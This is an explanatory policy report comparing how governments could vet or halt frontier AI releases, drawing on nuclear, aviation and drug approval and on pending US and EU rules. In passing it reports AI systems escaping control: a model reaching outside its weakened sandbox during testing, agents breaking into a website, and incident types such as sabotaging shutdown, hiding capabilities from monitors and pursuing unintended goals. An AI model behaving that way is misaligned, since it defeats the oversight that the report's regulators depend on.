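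Serious reactor accidents, like AI catastrophes, are too rare to have left a useful record. Engineers instead estimate their likelihood by breaking an accident into steps they can measure. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the backup cooling fails once in 1,000 times it is needed, a meltdown by that route should happen about once in a million years. The method goes wrong when one event causes several failures, as at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami knocked out backup generators after an earthquake had cut the grid connection.

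An AI developer also has layers of protection, such as refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring. But unlike a faulty pump, an attacker deliberately looks for ways around the backups. One technique may defeat several layers at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates would make the system look much safer than it is. A finding of "reasonable assurance" for an AI model would therefore rest less on measurement and more on judgement.

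The burden of proof in nuclear licensing can also be expensive to meet. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million working hours preparing one application, and the technical review took about three and a half years. The commission is held responsible for any accident at a plant it licenses, but not for the pollution from a coal plant that runs longer because a reactor is late, so it has more reason to fear wrongly approving a reactor than wrongly refusing one.

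### Aircraft and delegated inspection

A manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets its safety rules. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve tests and documents on its behalf. Commercial flying became extremely safe under this system, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows that it can still fail.

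Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had also certified the MAX as a version of a 1960s design, so the certification review concentrated on what had changed.

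In 2020, a House committee went further and found that Boeing had withheld crucial information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did work for the FAA reported some potential for undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over these employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

In December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. It let the planes keep flying with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on a repair. Boeing had needed to show that the design was safe to get it approved, but once the plane was in service, officials acted as though they needed a strong case to ground it. The FAA grounded the fleet after the second crash, later than most other countries, and kept it on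 the ground for 20 months.

AI developers also know their products better than any official does, and they change them late in development. A regulator could copy the FAA's use of company staff for routine checks, but it would need its own staff to test whatever could cause a catastrophe. It would also need a rule that any model changed significantly after the test must be tested again.

### Does AI meet the conditions for approval?

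Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that have made approval work for drugs, starting with a product that the regulator can identify. A drug is a particular molecule, but a model can change after approval when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and the company that deploys it may not be the one that built it. It is hard to say when the altered version counts as a new product, or whether earlier test results still apply to it.

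Patients care about survival, but drug trials often use an endpoint (the outcome a trial measures) that is quicker to observe, such as whether a tumour shrinks, as a stand-in. AI tests also measure stand-ins, such as the share of software flaws a model can find or how much it helps a novice in a laboratory. Nobody has yet shown how closely these scores follow the number of successful attacks.

Drug trials are also credible because regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and because side effects are common enough for statistics to be useful. AI testers have to imagine the harm first. Carpenter and Ezell compare this problem to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also point out how much supervision other industries get. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022,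 while CAISI has a budget of $15 million.

Other conditions are easier to meet. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres that are difficult to hide, and if the cost keeps the number of developers small, a regulator could know them all. But an unreleased model is still a risk, unlike a failed drug on a shelf, because thieves can steal the model and use it. A laboratory abroad can also ignore the rules.

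Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this makes approval impossible. Under the 1906 law, the federal government could only remove bad drugs after they went on sale. It gained the power to review drugs before sale in 1938 and began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, while medicine and statistics improved along the way. European drug regulators, which used to be laxer, moved towards the American standard, so strict rules don't always lead to a race to the bottom. Learning from experience is risky with AI, however, because the first failure might be a catastrophe.

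They wrote in 2024, and the evidence has improved unevenly since then. Cyber capabilities now come closest to meeting their conditions. Testers can give a model software with known flaws, count how many it exploits, and repeat the test on the next version within days. Biology has the trial with novices, but such trials are slow. Loss of control has no agreed endpoint. Congress could reasonably start by requiring approval for cyber risks alone, and testing and reporting for the rest until the measurements are better.

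### The case for mandatory vetting, and the replies

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that frontier models should have to pass a safety review before release, as medicines do. His main complaint is that the current review is voluntary, so a developer can withdraw from it. He would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access, put time limits on decisions to block a model, and raise CAISI's budget to at least $100 million a year.

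Castro rejects the comparison with drugs in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He thinks models are more like software or speech, for which people in the United States generally don't need permission but can be punished if they break the law. That approach suits a model that only writes text better than it suits an agent that can break into a website, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Punishment after a catastrophe also wouldn't pay for the damage.

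Castro's argument about speed is stronger. Developers release models every few months, and he says the FAA takes five to nine years to certify a new aircraft. Much of that time is spent building and testing the plane, and nobody proposes such a long review for AI. But even the FDA's 180-day review would take up half the useful life of a model that is replaced after a year. Sexton concedes that agencies can take years to act. An approval rule for AI would need reviews that take only weeks, which is feasible only if developers finish most of the testing before they apply.

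Castro also warns that foreign developers would carry on regardless. That matters less if the American model is well ahead, because even a few months' delay could give defenders time to fix their software. The gate should therefore cover only models clearly ahead of what attackers can already get, which would also exempt most developers.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects any vetting agency either to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates or to punish companies the president dislikes. It considers retaliation especially likely when a product can create expressive content. Castro similarly argues that Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War would have looked very different if officials could have held up all of the company's commercial releases.

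Sexton replies that the government already has this power in practice and used it on Fable 5. The Cato Institute partly agrees. It calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but says the White House's improvised system is in some ways worse, because a formal agency must decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow an appeal. Both want Congress to replace improvisation with a statute, though Cato wants a much narrower one. A statute would let a company challenge a refusal in court, as drug companies have been able to since 1938, though it wouldn't keep politics out entirely.

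Capture is harder to prevent. Carpenter and Ezell note that a firm with a stream of future products has a strong reason to behave well in front of its regulator and an equally strong one to befriend the staff. Sexton considers handing the reviews to licensed private auditors, as two House proposals suggest. This might make the reviews quicker and less political, but he admits that auditors paid by the developers could become rubber stamps. The pressure Boeing's employees reported suggests he is right to worry. Congress could reduce the danger by having the regulator choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all developers.

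The rules must also settle what happens if the agency doesn't act in time. Officials could block a release by doing nothing if every model had to wait for them, but automatic release on day 30 would reward a developer for handing over its results on day 29. Kelsey's "incomplete" letters suggest a compromise, in which the clock starts only when the developer has supplied the results of every test on a list published in advance. The agency would have to say early what was missing. Kelsey recalled that it "really was not sporting" to hold an application for sixty days and only then call it incomplete. If the agency missed its deadline after the clock started, the developer could release the model. For a model whose tests point to a possible catastrophe, the drug rule of 1962 is safer, because one missed deadline could do more harm than many months of delay.

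## Which AI laws and bills let a government stop a release, and on what showing?

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, and none of its three state laws on them lets an official stop a release. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn. Several bills in Congress would give federal officials a similar power, but they differ on whether officials may act before anyone gets hurt.

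### Three state laws that rest on disclosure

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give officials ways to check it. The evidence can then inform later laws.

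The Illinois law covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they measure catastrophic risk and decide whether to deploy a model. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously injured. Most of these duties begin in 2028.

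Illinois also requires an independent audit every year. New York requires only one, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements about safety without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the big accounting companies could already do the work, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. TechNet's objection is weakened by the fact that auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, rather than whether a model is safe. This also means a company with a weak plan can pass by following it.

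A developer that breaks the Illinois law faces a civil penalty of up to $3 million, which only the attorney general can pursue. For a developer above the $500 million revenue threshold, one such penalty would be at most 0.6% of a year's revenue. From 2027, Illinois also prohibits material misstatements about catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore release a model against the advice of half its testers and still comply fully if it reports its assessment honestly.

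### A European power to withdraw a model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents don't show whether it has complied with the Act or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission an alert. Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

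The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the 2024 text, these enforcement powers were to start in August 2026.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures that reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The test is therefore vaguer for the harsher measures, although a court might well expect stronger evidence for them. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release.

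### The FRONTIER Act and its verifiers

The most detailed proposal in Washington is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The House has not passed it. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce secretary would appoint, but it authorises no budget for the new office.

The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test is close to the earlier formula, in which an official should approve a model if (1 − p) × B > p × L. It has the same weaknesses, including that no one has a way to measure p for an unprecedented attack.

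Independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary, would apply this test. They would check whether a developer followed its safety plan, as an Illinois auditor does, and also whether the plan and the developer's handling of risks are good enough. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry.

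A developer would need a verifier only if it and its affiliates have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. These checks would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

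The developer would choose its own verifier. Private auditing of AI shares this weakness with Boeing's system of in-house inspectors. But the bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. That exception might also lead verifiers to protect themselves by recommending every repair they can think of. Verifiers would seldom face lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence".

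Neither a verifier nor a failed benefits test could stop a release. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce secretary, who would decide whether to issue an emergency order.

### What would the Secretary have to show?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would need to find a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute materially to that incident by helping someone develop or release a weapon, including a cyber weapon; by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful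 human oversight; or by escaping control.

The bill does not define "material", so officials could disagree about whether a 1% chance qualifies. The trigger also leaves out benefits, so a model could pass the verifiers' test because its benefits were enormous and still be subject to an emergency order.

The definition of catastrophic risk also addresses marginal risk by excluding information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can rely on this exclusion if a library has the same information, but not if only a rival's chatbot does. This would stop developers from justifying each small increase in danger by pointing to one another's latest release.

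It would also have weakened Anthropic's main argument in June, that other models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic's lawyers could still have replied that the weapons part of the definition covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and that help from a rival's public model arguably is available. Before passing the bill, Congress should settle whether such help counts as publicly available, since a dispute about a jailbreak could depend on the answer.

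The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to repair the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
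4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
5. He can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The government thus carries the burden of proof, but the standard is unclear because the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". The Secretary's independence as a judge is also doubtful, because he can appoint the hearing officer and makes the final determination on an order he issued himself. He must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need her agreement.

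Another clause could discourage good testing. It requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if he has published methods for making one, so a secretary who published none would never have to prepare an assessment.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A federal district court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary and capricious. The Fable 5 suspension lasted nineteen days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended before a hearing decision and without any court review. Anthropic's fastest remedy would have been applying to rescind the order, which the Secretary would have had to answer within 14 days.

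Still, Anthropic would have been better off than it was in June. Every order must state its basis, the conditions for lifting it and any fix that would remove the danger. Congress gets a copy within three days. The public sees only final orders, with redactions.

According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, these orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit may be easy to avoid. In his June letter, Lutnick cited export law and foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same and deny that he was acting on catastrophic risk. A court would then have to decide what his real reason was.

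### Review before release, or shutdown after an incident

The American AI Security Act, a bill by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would require a government review before release. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A substantially modified model would need another review.

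The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a single 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

The 60-day maximum and the release by default both resemble provisions of the 1938 drug law. The NSA would need the power Frances Kelsey had to declare an application incomplete. Otherwise, a developer could hand over its most important test results in the last week. Release by default also gives the government a reason to finish on time, which it wouldn't have if a missed deadline blocked the release.

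Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. This is a good argument for letting the NSA test cyber capabilities, which it understands well, but a weaker one for relying on the agency to assess biological weapons.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems or cut off particular users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use these controls only after determining that an incident "has occurred" outside testing. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office also describes the power as one for use after a serious incident.

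Four kinds of incident count:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The government would therefore have to show that an incident has already happened, which is easier to prove than a forecast. But test results alone would never justify an order. For example, Mythos 5.2 reaching outside its weakened sandbox in 3.1% of tasks wouldn't have counted, because it happened during structured testing. The same behaviour in a customer's network might count even if it did no damage, because the last two kinds of incident have no minimum harm.

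The Kill Switch Act gives developers less protection after an order than the FRONTIER Act does. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, that counts as a refusal. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no expiry date for the order. The bill does require the Secretary's action to be proportionate, so a minor incident might justify only a restriction on certain accounts.

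### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has privately shared a draft AI bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it could foresee a disaster in the near future that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

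Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's review before a restriction, having lost nineteen days of sales to a letter that no judge had seen. But anyone who distrusts the Commerce secretary also has reason to like the idea, because he would have to present evidence beforehand rather than weeks later. However, a judge without technical training might need days to understand a jailbreak that an attacker could use within hours. Congress could allow a very short order while the judge considers the case.

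Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have discussed a broader law with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They have considered a duty of care, which would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could also block certain models, subject to a challenge in federal court. In September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

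| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Systemic risk or non-compliance | Imminent catastrophic risk | Planned release or major change | Incident outside testing | Near-term catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce secretary | NSA | Homeland Security secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
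| Burden of proof | Commission | Secretary, at a hearing | Developer supplies access and information; NSA evaluates | Secretary determines that an incident occurred | Commerce, as the party asking |
| Standard of proof | "Necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal | "Adequate evidence", undefined | NSA's assessment of dangerous capabilities | None stated | Not public |
| Time limit | None for a withdrawal | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | 30 days, plus 30 | None for the order | Not public |
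| Default | Model stays available | Release goes ahead, and orders lapse | Release goes ahead after the deadline | Model stays available until an order, which then has no expiry | Release goes ahead unless the judge stops it |
| Court review | EU courts | District court, after a final order | MeriTalk mentions none | Appeals court, petition within 60 days | Judge decides first |

### One jailbreak under three bills

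Suppose a large developer gives the NSA a new model and plans to release it 30 days later. On day 20, outside testers find a jailbreak that makes the model search for software flaws. Two fictional laboratories, Alder and Birch, rate the jailbreak on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Alder tries it on 40 common programs, finds that older models detect all the same flaws, and rates it CJS-1, near the bottom. Birch tries it on control software for water plants, finds three flaws that every older model missed, and rates it CJS-4, the top level. Both laboratories ran their tests correctly. The developer expects to finish a proper safeguard 45 days after the planned release date.

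Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA has 10 days left and would probably take the extension. It could repeat Birch's test on other control systems and recommend that the developer block such requests until the safeguard is ready. The developer would have to follow that recommendation before release. If the NSA concluded that Alder was right, the release might be delayed unnecessarily by up to 30 days. If the NSA hadn't finished by day 60, the developer could release the model with the dispute unresolved.

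Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model on day 30 unless the Commerce secretary intervened. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that Birch's finding applies to real water plants. If it does, he sees a 10% chance that someone will use the jailbreak in a $5 billion attack on them before the safeguard is ready. The overall chance of an attack is 4%, and the expected loss is $200 million. If release during those 45 days would bring $300 million in benefits without an attack, its expected value is still about $88 million:

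(0.96 × $300 million) − (0.04 × $5 billion) = $88 million

A verifier who accepted these numbers could call the protection acceptable. But the Secretary could call a 4% chance of a $5 billion attack foreseeable and material, and suspend the model. He would do better to use his power to restrict only particular uses or users. Blocking requests that involve industrial control software would remove most of the danger that Birch found while keeping most of the $300 million in benefits.

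At a hearing, the developer would see Birch's results and could point out that three flaws in a laboratory are far from proof of $5 billion in damage. The Secretary would then need evidence about real water plants, such as how many run the vulnerable software and whether their operators could switch to manual control.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not let Homeland Security act before release, even if everyone agreed with Birch, because no incident has occurred outside testing. If the model were released and a criminal used the jailbreak to do $20 million in damage, the damage would still be below the $100 million threshold. Officials might argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but the developer could reply that the model was only following the criminal's instructions. The case for an order would be much stronger if the damage reached $100 million, but by then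 the victims would already have been harmed.

Delay does the most harm if Alder is right, and the AI Kill Switch Act causes no delay. If Birch is right, the American AI Security Act is the most likely to catch the problem before release, because it requires someone to look for it. An official who can't decide which of them is right ends up allowing the release under all three bills. None of them works like the 1962 drug law, which keeps a product off the market until officials approve it.

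### The position in December 2026

The accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary and gives no official the power to stop a release. The signatories include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", but the accord allows for later regulation.

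Congress has passed none of the bills. They will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

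Some Republicans may provide them. Moran will help lead a new AI safety caucus, which already has more than two dozen House members from both parties. But Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes, Lau and colleagues report. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover, while Trahan's new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Developers want a single set of rules, so she could lose some industry support as well as Obernolte's.

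The first federal AI law may not include a gate. AP lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also want a kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Until Congress passes a law, a Commerce secretary who wants to stop a release can try the export powers that Lutnick used in June, which require no hearing and allow very little court review.

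## Can a regulator approve in stages instead of saying yes or no?

A regulator who can't tell how dangerous a model is can let a small group use it, collect evidence while they do, and decide later whether to let others use it. This may be better than allowing full release or refusing it. Drug regulators have approved some products on provisional evidence since 1992, and AI companies have tried staged releases.

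### How conditional approval works

A conditional approval for an AI model would have five parts:

1. Limited users: The regulator decides who may use the model first, such as 200 hospitals, banks and power companies.
2. Evidence: The developer and the regulator agree in advance what to measure and which results would count as failure.
3. Conditions: The developer might have to keep logs, block certain uses and report incidents within a day.
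4. Expiry date: The permission ends after, say, 60 days unless the regulator extends it.
5. Withdrawal: The regulator can end the permission early if something goes wrong.

If an approval has an expiry date, the developer must produce the evidence by then or stop supplying the model. Otherwise, the model stays in use until the regulator has built a case for removing it. The FRONTIER Act puts its time limits on the government's restrictions instead, so delay under that bill favours the developer.

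Limited use is a good way to settle disputes about how a model behaves in ordinary work. If one expert expects a classifier to block half of defenders' legitimate requests and another expects 2%, a month of logs will be enough to tell who was closer. Regulators can also use logs to check whether agents stay within their permissions on a customer's network. But people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable will probably still disagree after reading the logs.

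### Accelerated approval of drugs

To get ordinary FDA approval, a company must show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. For serious diseases, accelerated approval lets the company rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, if the effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, often while the drug is on sale. According to the US health department's inspector general in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely".

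Many confirmatory trials finish late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of the 67 US cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in August 2025 had passed their deadlines, compared with 4 of 78 in China. The United States had withdrawn 23 cancer approvals that rested on trials without a comparison group, after an average of five years and, in one case, ten. China had withdrawn only two, so its lower share of missed deadlines doesn't show that it removes failed drugs any faster.

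*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 166 accelerated approvals for cancer from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61% had become full approvals, 18% had ended in withdrawal and 20% were still open. The median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal, so patients could typically get a drug that failed for longer than it took a successful one to win full approval.

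*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 early approvals and about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. About 17% of the patients took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and only 45% took one that trials showed to prolong survival. Early access still added an estimated 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of those years.

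The programme could therefore do a lot of good even though most patients received no proven survival benefit. A few very good drugs made up for many disappointing ones. That reasoning is weaker for AI because the damage from one harmful model could outweigh the benefits of several good ones, and it might fall on people who never used the model.

### Aduhelm

Aduhelm, Biogen's brand name for aducanumab, was a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical large trials because an interim analysis suggested that the drug would not slow patients' decline. Fuller data then showed a benefit in one trial but not in the other. Biogen applied for ordinary approval, and in November 2020 the FDA put four questions to a committee of eleven outside experts:

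| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the successful trial, on its own, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in patients' brains? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the data, can the successful trial serve as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

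The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021 because it reduced plaques. The agency had never asked the committee whether fewer plaques were likely to mean slower decline. According to *A review of public comments*, the experts did not discuss accelerated approval because a senior FDA official had indicated that the agency wasn't considering it. Dunn (2021), who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, told the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* that officials had returned to the idea after the vote. Dunn also cited the great need for a treatment.

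FDA staff also disagreed with one another. The agency's statistical reviewer opposed any approval and saw no compelling link between plaques and patients' health. The neuroscience office's clinical lead and the Office of Clinical Pharmacology thought the drug deserved full approval. Three members of the outside committee resigned in protest.

European and Japanese regulators refused Aduhelm, as *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies for Alzheimer's Disease* recounts. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would drop the drug. According to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, the company said it was moving resources elsewhere and denied any concern about safety or effectiveness. It also ended the confirmatory trial, so the question that made the approval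 conditional may never be answered.

The FDA's decision to rely on plaque removal looks better in hindsight than the committee's votes suggest. Lecanemab, another drug that removes plaques, received accelerated approval in January 2023, and a confirmatory trial verified its benefit later that year. This supports using plaque removal as a surrogate for clinical benefit, but it doesn't show that Aduhelm worked.

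The FDA's procedure is harder to defend, because officials changed the measure of success after seeing the results. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if a model failed an agreed test of its safeguards and she approved it because it had done well on a different test. She should set the measure in writing before the first user gets access, and take any new measure back to her outside experts.

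Aduhelm was not typical. HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals and found comparable problems in only three, even though it had picked ten of the drugs because of concerns about them. One of the three, eteplirsen, shows how one lenient decision can lead to others. The FDA approved it for a muscle-wasting disease in 2016 over its own review team's objections. A reviewer of a later drug doubted that the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. AI developers would similarly ask for whatever terms a rival had received.

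The third drug, which doctors prescribed to prevent premature births, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019. Its maker refused to withdraw it and asked for a hearing, which took two years to arrange. The FDA ended the approval in April 2023, twelve years after granting it. If the approval had come with an expiry date, the company would have borne the losses from those delays.

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Congress also created a council within the FDA to keep the agency's decisions consistent. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define which drugs must go to this council, but the FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. For AI, the rule about starting trials early is most worth copying. A developer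 should have its logging and incident reporting running before the first outside customer signs in.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the most informative attempt so far at staged access to an AI model. It gave selected defenders access to Mythos from April 2026. *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

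By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious. They judged 91% to be real flaws and 62% to be serious ones.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they had no time to write fixes. Anthropic expected many more fixes, since it was still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure. The security firm VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public list of findings and questioned whether some were genuine vulnerabilities and whether they were as severe as the model had rated them.

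A laboratory test could have measured how many flaws Mythos finds, but not how quickly volunteers repair them. Early access for defenders protects the public only if they fix the flaws before attackers get a similar model. A regulator should therefore count repairs when deciding whether to end a stage. If the number of unrepaired flaws is still growing on day 30, she might do more good by paying for maintainers than by admitting more organisations that search for flaws.

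Other developers stage access too. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies in June and runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In September it said its Astra model would go on general release, but only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

Vetting doesn't always keep unapproved users out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme.

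### Who gets in first?

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the White House objected to adding about 70 more, partly on security grounds. The article reports that officials also feared Anthropic was short of computing power and that extra users would limit the government's own access. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If officials did have those fears, the government had a conflict of interest, because it was deciding whether to admit users who would compete with it for access.

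The objection did not last. Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), after several weeks of work with the US government and others. It wanted organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

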